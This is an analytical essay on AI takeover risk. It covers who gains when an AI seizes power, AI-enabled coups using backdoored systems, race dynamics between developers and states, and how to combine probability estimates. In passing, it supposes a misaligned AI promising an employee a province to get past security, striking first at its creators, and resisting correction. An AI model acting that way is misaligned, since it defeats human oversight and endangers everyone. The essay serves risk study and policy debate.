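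The weakness of this comparison is that it considers the average person and the average AI, rather than those that would seize power. Suppose we score how well different rulers would treat people, with 100 for very well, 0 for complete neglect and negative scores for cruelty, and the scores follow bell curves. People average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. AIs average 60, but we know much less about them, so their standard deviation is 30. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, the people who seized it would average about 26 and the AIs about 14, even though AIs score higher overall.

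The result depends on why an AI takes over. If developers failed to teach AIs to stay within limits but gave them otherwise decent values, those that seized power would still average 60. If the whole training went wrong, as with models that had learned only to please their judges, the average could be very low. We can't infer which of these to expect from the good behavior of present models.

For people alive now, the ranking also depends on what they fear most. A dictator needs breathable air and probably wants some human company, so he is much less likely than an AI to let everyone die as a side effect of industry. He has values other people would recognise, even if he applies them mainly to his friends. He will also grow old unless his machines find a way to prevent it, and his heirs may be kinder, while an AI could preserve its goals indefinitely. But he may hate some group of people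 enough to make their lives worse than death.

AI rule might be better than a cruel dictatorship and still be far worse than what most people have now. The comparison matters mainly for choosing precautions. A plan that prevents AI takeover by giving a few people sole control of the most powerful systems replaces one danger with another, and which is worse depends a great deal on who those people are.

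## Working out what the creators would gain or lose

Someone who used obedient AI to become dictator would presumably count that as a gain. So the claim that the creators would lose along with everyone else cannot hold for every system able to take over, because the outcome depends on whose goals the system serves.

### Whose goals the system serves

If a company builds a system able to take over, and the system obeys the company, the creators could gain enormous wealth and power, while everyone else would depend on their restraint. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "alignment target" for the group whose goals a system shares. Any part of that group can use the system at the expense of everyone outside the group. If the system obeys only the company's chief executive, the engineers who built it are as exposed as the public.

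A system might instead follow values that protect people generally. It would not sacrifice other people for its creators, so they could not use it to rule, and it might refuse some of their orders. They would still share in whatever medicine and wealth it produced. If such a system took control in order to protect people, the creators would lose their say in the world's affairs, as everyone would, but they might still be better off overall than they are today.

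We can conclude that the creators would lose too only if the system obeys nobody and pursues goals that nobody intended. Both conditions are premises of the default argument. Someone who says the creators would die with everyone else has therefore already assumed that training went wrong, and cannot use the system's power alone as evidence.

Creators can also lose control of a system whose goals stay the same. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares its creators' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change as theirs do. Suppose a company trains a system in January to make the company as large as possible, and its leaders change their minds in June. A system with only static alignment would keep pursuing the January goal and might resist correction, in which case the leaders would have lost control of it.

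### Whether an uncontrolled system would favour its builders

People often feel grateful to those who made or raised them. An AI might pick up something similar from human writing, but the default argument gives no reason to expect this. The engineers who maintain its computers might stay useful to it for longer than most people, but not indefinitely.

Insiders might try to bargain with the AI. An AI that needed an employee's help to get past security could promise him a province in return. Once it had taken control, no court could enforce the promise, so he would have to hope that it valued keeping promises for their own sake. Owning shares in the company would not help either. A founder's shares are worth something because courts and police uphold the records of her ownership, and after a takeover the AI would decide how much those records counted.

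The creators would be in more danger than other people in one respect. Soares's point that defeated people might build a rival superintelligence applies most directly to those who built the first one. They would also know its weaknesses. An AI that had barely won would therefore have good reason to act against them first.

An AI's goal can refer to its creators without protecting them. In Bostrom's imagined example, a system meant to make its sponsor happy puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain. A system whose goal was high marks from a company's staff might likewise focus on the staff without regard for their welfare. The creators' best hope is therefore much the same as everyone else's, that the system gives at least a little weight to people's welfare.

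### How creators could seize power themselves

A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Obedient AI could do much of their work. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use such AI to seize power. The group's system might plan the operation, break into government networks and operate weapons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a group could take control covertly, or manipulate people into accepting it willingly. They also mention backdoors, hidden triggers that a developer trains into a system and can later use to control it. A company that supplied an army with systems containing backdoors might command them without the army's knowledge.

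Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. The controller could be one company, a project leader or part of the security services. To guard against this, the system would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project built quickly and in secret would leave time for the necessary political oversight.

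Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the same warning in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. They argue that an individual or small group could gain control over humanity's future by getting superintelligences to serve its own goals. Kokotajlo is better known for warning about misaligned AI, but solving misalignment would not remove the risk of people using AI to seize control.

The plotters would also be taking a risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to rely on the AI and cannot easily have people monitor it at the same time. Suppose a chief executive values her present position at 80, ruling the world at 100 and losing everything at 0. Even if the coup is certain to succeed, she should attempt it only if she thinks the system is more than 80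 per cent likely to hand her the power it has seized. An ambitious person with less to lose would accept worse odds, and anyone might overestimate the odds if the system had always obeyed before.

### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI systems obey reduces the risk of an AI takeover but can increase the risk of misuse, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that won't follow instructions. They cite Anthropic researchers who acknowledged that one of their training methods would make it easier to train harmful systems.

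Who can misuse a technique depends on how much access to the model it requires. Any user can try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Retraining it requires more access, and usually only the developer or someone who has stolen the model can change its internal workings directly. Developers are therefore best placed both to make a system safe and to turn it to their own ends. Even corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, can be misused, because a system that lets people correct its goals also lets them replace good goals with bad ones.

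Developers could train systems to resist misuse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a highly capable agent with this aim would largely succeed. But customers want assistants that follow instructions, and a system that resists its developers for good reasons could also resist them for bad ones.

Alignment research can reduce the overall danger even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose people misuse a controllable system 10 per cent of the time, while an uncontrollable one seizes control 60 per cent of the time. If research raises the chance that the system is controllable from 50 to 90 per cent, the risk of misuse rises from 5 to 9 per cent, but the risk of takeover falls from 30 to 6 per cent, so the total falls from 35 to 15 per cent. In this example, making control more likely reduces the total risk as long as misuse of a controllable system is less likely than takeover by an uncontrollable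 one.

The creators have less reason to worry about misuse than about takeover, because they share the risk of takeover with everyone else but might profit from misuse. Outsiders therefore have a particular interest in measures that reduce both, such as independent inspections and a slower AI race. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many such social measures involve no trade-off between the two risks.

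### A race between two developers

A developer may build a dangerous system because refusing would let a rival get ahead. Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If an AI takes over, both get a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the one that finishes first gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it always finishes first.

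| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10 per cent risk: 54 each | 40 per cent risk: A 12, B 60 |
| **A rushes** | 40 per cent risk: A 60, B 12 | 60 per cent risk: 24 each |

When both are careful, for example, each gets an average of 60 if there is no takeover, and the chance of no takeover is 0.9, so each can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54. If B is careful, A gets 60 by rushing and 54 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 24 by rushing and 12 by being careful. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. They end up with a 60 per cent risk of takeover, although both would have preferred 10 per cent.

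This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a moderate change in the numbers would make it a different game. A developer that rushes alone gets 100 multiplied by the probability that no takeover happens. If the risk of takeover exceeds 46 per cent, it gets less than the 54 it would have had by being careful like its rival. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent, so that the lone rusher gets 50 and its careful rival gets 10. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival, but rushing is still the best reply to a rival that rushes, because it brings 24 instead of 10. At that risk, being careful is the better choice only for a developer that thinks its rival is more than about 78 per cent likely to be careful too.

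A new safety technique can therefore increase the risk of takeover. Suppose both developers are being careful because one who rushed alone would face a 50 per cent risk, and a new technique cuts this to 40 per cent. Rushing is now worthwhile, so both rush, and the risk of takeover rises from 10 per cent to 60. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer's safety research is less reassuring if it also leads the developer to go faster, though this is not a reason to withhold the techniques.

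Sharing the prize would help more reliably. In the original game, if the loser got more than about 33 instead of 20, being careful would become the best reply to a careful rival. If the loser got more than 50, being careful would be the best reply whatever the rival did.

### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ, with all levels equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

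A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The loser's 20 out of 100 in the two-developer game corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/μ in its chance of winning. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which loses it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

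s = μ/(en), or full safety if this is more than 1.

If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.8, the risk of disaster is 37.5 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because cutting safety then helps a team little compared with skill.

The less obvious result is about information. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2, and each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster.

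| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's skill | 0 per cent |
| Only their own skill | 33 per cent |
| Everyone's skill | 42 per cent |

A team that doesn't know its own skill or its rivals' has little reason to cut safety, because the cut probably won't change who wins. If it knows it is weak, it has more reason to gamble. When everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always safest, and that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

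AI companies learn a good deal about one another from test scores and product releases, so they are closer to the bottom of the table than the top. But the model is heavily simplified. In it, a team always gains speed by giving up safety, and the teams choose only once instead of learning from accidents.

### When racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that racing would be self-defeating if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, as those who want the US to race assume. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the system was ready. An advantage that large would also probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even a controlled system might still end democracy in the country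 that built it.

Secrecy does not solve the first problem. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up and there is nothing to gain from racing, but if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Fear can still make a country race to build a superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US is 90 per cent confident that it could control one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese military dominance as no better than losing control to an AI. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for waiting, so the US builds. The result depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. If a Chinese system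 were also 10 per cent likely to escape control, the US would do better to wait as long as it considered Chinese dominance less than about 44 per cent as bad as an uncontrolled AI.

The 20 per cent also depends on what the US does, since China may be building mainly because it expects the US to. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. The two-developer game becomes a trust dilemma when a lone rusher's risk exceeds 46 per cent. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a country if the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to choose it too. When a race is dangerous enough, even imperfect inspections might provide that much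 confidence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about how close each team was to winning made matters worse. But inspectors could check whether a country was running a forbidden project, for example by looking for enormous data centres, without revealing how good its researchers were. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspections would become harder if developers learned to train such systems on many scattered computers or with far less computing power.

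The larger weakness is that their conclusion holds only if leaders agree about the danger. A government that puts the risk of racing alone at 10 per cent is not, by its own estimate, in a trust dilemma, and it will race whatever inspections of its rival show.

### Other reasons to build

Doubt about the risk matters even if most developers judge it correctly. Suppose a developer that rushed alone would face a 50 per cent risk, but each of ten developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly estimating it at well below 46 per cent. There is then about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them decides to rush. The first to move is likely to be one of the most optimistic, and the others may then follow because they no longer expect anyone to hold back.

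Developers may also believe that their rivals are less careful. If the head of one company thinks his own system has a 20 per cent chance of taking over and his rival's has a 40 per cent chance, he can regard winning the race as a service to humanity. His rival may think the same about him. They can't both be right, and by competing they may make both systems more dangerous than either would have been alone.

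Then there is the wish to escape ageing and death. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a risk x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

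(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching, but waiting may make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula puts the best delay at about nine years, when the risk would be about 19 per cent. For someone who expects to live only another ten years, it gives about four months. An elderly founder might therefore sincerely believe that launching soon was worth the danger, even though most of the people exposed to it would be better off waiting.

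Bostrom limits the argument to people who are already alive, and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Even within those limits, the go/no-go calculation counts years of life without regard to who gets them. By that measure, killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would be worthwhile, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient chooses her own operation, whereas a company would be choosing for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse.

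Binder concludes that even humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. If humanity also cares about later generations, it has far more to lose than one person's remaining years. Bostrom adds that the people who launch a successful system might receive a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. A creator who very much wants to live can therefore still take a gamble that would be bad for everyone else.

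### What company leaders said about pacing in 2026

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for faster AI development in papers they had recently posted. He finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Later in 2026, OpenAI and other rivals supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, but Nvidia's Huang did not. Nvidia sells chips to the competing companies, so it would presumably lose sales in a slowdown whichever of them was ahead.

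METR found that Anthropic's own models were meanwhile improving faster than before. A company can go faster while sincerely asking everyone to slow down. In the two-developer game, a developer that expects its rival to rush does best by rushing too, but would much prefer that both were careful. However, an insincere developer would make the same request, because every developer gains when its rival is careful. The leaders' statements therefore show that they know about the race, but not that they would stop if the others did.

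Katzke and Futerman call a public promise a relatively weak commitment, because a state that breaks it risks only its credibility or some other social penalty. Actions that would hurt anyone trying to win the race are more informative, such as admitting inspectors who can report a broken promise or halting work while a rival catches up. A brief halt to repair a fault after an accident is less informative, since a company determined to win would also want to fix something that could ruin its product.

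Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no treaty and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. He thinks that if the US and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including secret projects and accusations of cheating that lead to conflict.

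If he had to give practical advice, Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they have the capability, then be prepared to slow down before full deployment, when they can study the actual system. Researchers may well learn most from a month's delay at that stage, but a developer would also find it hardest to stop then, because the prize would be within reach and a rival might be only weeks behind.

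## Combining the judgements into a probability

How fast an AI developer should go depends partly on how likely it thinks a takeover is. To estimate this probability, it has to combine separate judgements about what AI systems could do, what they would want and how people would respond. The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to calculate a different probability by mistake.

### Carlsmith's six factors

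Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong reasons to | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
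| 4. Some released systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Practically all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity. His low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, mainly because he had become more worried about premises two to five. He told his Harvard audience that in some moods he would say 40 per cent or higher.

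Suppose we already know that people can build such systems and have strong reasons to. The first two factors then become 1, and the other four give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. This is not the chance that an AI able to take over would do so, because it still includes the 40 per cent for premise 5, which is largely a judgement about whether people could stop the systems. For a system able to take over, that question is mostly settled.

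Leaving out premises 5 and 6 gives 0.40 × 0.65, or 26 per cent. This is closer to the chance that an AI able to seize control would do so, but it is still the chance that misaligned systems, taken together, do a trillion dollars of damage. Many of those systems might be far too weak to take over. A system strong enough to do so might have more reason to try, or its developers might have trained it more carefully, so we can't infer what it would do from Carlsmith's figures.

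### Separating ability from behaviour

The conditional question needs a factor of its own. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that by some date a developer builds a system with a realistic prospect of taking over. If it exists, there is a 0.3 chance that it tries. An attempt has a 0.7 chance of success, and a successful takeover has a 0.5 chance of killing most people. Then:

- the chance of a takeover is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 12.6 per cent;
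- the chance of a takeover that kills most people is 12.6 × 0.5 = 6.3 per cent.

Only the 0.3 is about whether such a system would try to take over. The chance that the system, once built, would try and succeed is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. A treaty that cut the chance of anyone building it from 0.6 to 0.1 would reduce the overall chance of a takeover to 2.1 per cent, but the 21 per cent would stay the same.

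The chance of success also has to be conditional on the system trying, because a system is more likely to try when it expects to win. Suppose takeover is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the system tries with probability 0.5 and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. If it is hard, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.7, but most attempts happen when takeover is easy, so about 83 per cent of them succeed. The chance of a takeover is then 15 per cent instead of 12.6 per cent.

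### Five systems instead of one

Suppose that five such systems exist and that each has an independent 30 per cent chance of trying to take over. The chance that none tries is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one tries is about 83 per cent. If each attempt also had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of a takeover would be about 69 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a single system.

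Independence is doubtful because developers train their systems in similar ways, so rival models may share a fault. Copies of one model are even more alike and can influence one another. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a swarm of 700. Counting their behaviour as 700 independent decisions would be a mistake, since nearly all of them ran on the same model and they exchanged messages.

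Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that all five developers use a training method with a serious fault. With the fault, each system is 90 per cent likely to try to take over. Without it, each is 10 per cent likely to. Each system is still 30 per cent likely to try overall, but the chances for the group change a great deal:

| | At least one tries | All five try |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 83% | 0.2% |
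| Systems that may share a fault | 56% | 15% |
| Systems that always act alike | 30% | 30% |

If AI systems' faults are shared rather than independent, it is less likely that any system tries to seize control, but much more likely that they all do. This matters because people might need one AI's help against another. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that a rogue AI would have to outsmart people advised by the second-best AI. That is much less reassuring if the second-best AI has the same fault as the best one.

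### What published estimates are about

Estimates of AI risk don't all concern the same event, though people often quote them side by side as if they did. Christiano alone has answered several different questions. Infobae reports the figures he gave in September 2026, and Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* reports one from his November lectures, where he also made the coin-flip estimate. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who studies AI, gave his estimate in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Hinton's is from Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and Understanding AI quotes Amodei's.

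| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None stated | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None stated | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | Developers take the fastest and easiest path | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Misalignment prevents normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |
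| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Tegmark, September 2026 | People lose control | The next few decades | An "unfettered race" to build billions of superintelligent robots | "Way above 50%" |
| Hinton | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | None stated | 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |

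Christiano's one-year figure of 20 per cent covers a wider event than the 4 per cent he gave two months earlier, since a failed takeover could also do enough damage to end normal life. The two figures therefore don't show that his estimate rose fivefold. Infobae reports that over the same two months he raised the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI research from 50 per cent to about two thirds. If his risk estimate rose in proportion, it would have risen only from 4 to about 5 per cent. The coin flip assumes that developers take the fastest path, whereas the 22 per cent he gave for takeover in 2023 was an overall figure, according to Longterm Wiki, so comparing them doesn't show that his estimate has more than doubled.

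Time periods are just as easy to confuse. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade in the body of the Los Angeles Times article, but "this decade" in the summary above it. The same risk spread over only the rest of the 2020s would be roughly three times as high per year.

None of the figures in the table is the chance that a system able to take over would do so. If we treat Christiano's loss of control as takeover, his 15 per cent could combine a 50 per cent chance that an able system exists within three years with a 30 per cent chance that it then takes over, or it could equally combine chances of 20 and 75 per cent. In a statement that Raj quotes in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano came closer to addressing what an able system would do, writing that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without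 more robust alignment". The statement gives no number and doesn't cover what a better-trained system would do.

Sceptics are also answering different questions. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities. The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Someone could agree with both and still think that an AI able to seize control would try to do so.

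Surveys collect more opinions but have similar problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes several from before ChatGPT. In a 2012–14 survey, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20 per cent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 per cent. In a later survey of people working on AI safety and governance, the median was about 10 per cent, or about 25 per cent if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

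These surveys are too old to show what experts think in 2026. Their results also depended on who answered. People who think the subject is silly may not respond, and people who work on AI safety usually chose the field because they were worried. Carlsmith admits to the same problem with his friends and colleagues.

### Numbers without a reference class

An insurer can estimate a house's risk of fire from how often similar houses, its reference class, have burned down. There is no reference class for AI takeover.

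Christiano grants this, and says any number, whether 10, 50 or 90 per cent, is somebody's subjective opinion. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But Digital Watch reports that he has also called such numbers "all just gut feelings".

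Experience won't correct these opinions quickly. Suppose we think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and one gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster within a year while the other gives 1 per cent. If the year passes quietly, our confidence in the first should fall only from 50 to about 45 per cent. If the disaster happens, nobody may survive to compare the forecasts. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as how fast AI research will accelerate, are easier to check.

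Carlsmith also doubts his estimate because his argument describes a very specific way the future could go, and he suspects that such visions usually turn out to be wrong. He still prefers rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because numbers make disagreements easier to pin down. He also points out that our actions often amount to bets about the future even if we never make a forecast. For example, a company that releases a powerful model is betting that the risk is acceptable.

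Estimating the factors separately can also show a disagreement that isn't visible in the total. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an able system will exist and a 10 per cent chance that it would then take over, while another puts these at 10 and 50 per cent. Both put the risk at 5 per cent. But if they learn that a developer has built such a system, the first person's estimate should rise to 10 per cent and the second's to 50.

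A range reflects the uncertainty in these judgements better than a single figure. In the example with one system, if the chance that it tries to take over is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance of a takeover is between about 4 and 25 per cent, a range too wide to justify arguing over whether the risk is 12 or 13 per cent.

### Hedged steps and doubts counted twice

Cautious people are reluctant to call anything 95 per cent likely, which can make them underestimate the probability of a conclusion that depends on many steps. If someone gives each of six steps 80 per cent, the product is 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be 74 per cent. Splitting the same argument into ten steps at 80 per cent lowers the result to 11 per cent. The same caution can also make people overestimate the risk. If someone lists six things that must all go right to prevent a takeover, and gives each 80 per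 cent, the risk comes out at 74 per cent.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The result was again about 5 per cent. He doesn't consider this much of a check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Using fewer premises has its own danger, because a single premise can hide several things that all have to happen. It helps to estimate the conclusion's probability directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

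Counting one doubt twice also makes the total too low. Suppose a reader of Carlsmith's argument believes that people respond well to early warnings, and therefore halves the probabilities of both premise 4 and premise 5. The total falls from about 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. But premise 5 assumes that premise 4 is true, so warnings have already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. The reader should halve the probability of premise 4 and then ask how well people would respond after already responding badly. If premise 5 stays at 40 per cent, the total is 2.6 per cent, and the earlier failure might be a reason to raise premise 5 above 40.

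A reader can make the same mistake in the example with one system. If he doubts that intelligence brings much power, he might lower the 0.6, because few systems would then be able to take over. If he also lowers the 0.7 because an attempt would probably fail, he has counted the same doubt twice, unless he has a separate reason to think that even an able system would fail.
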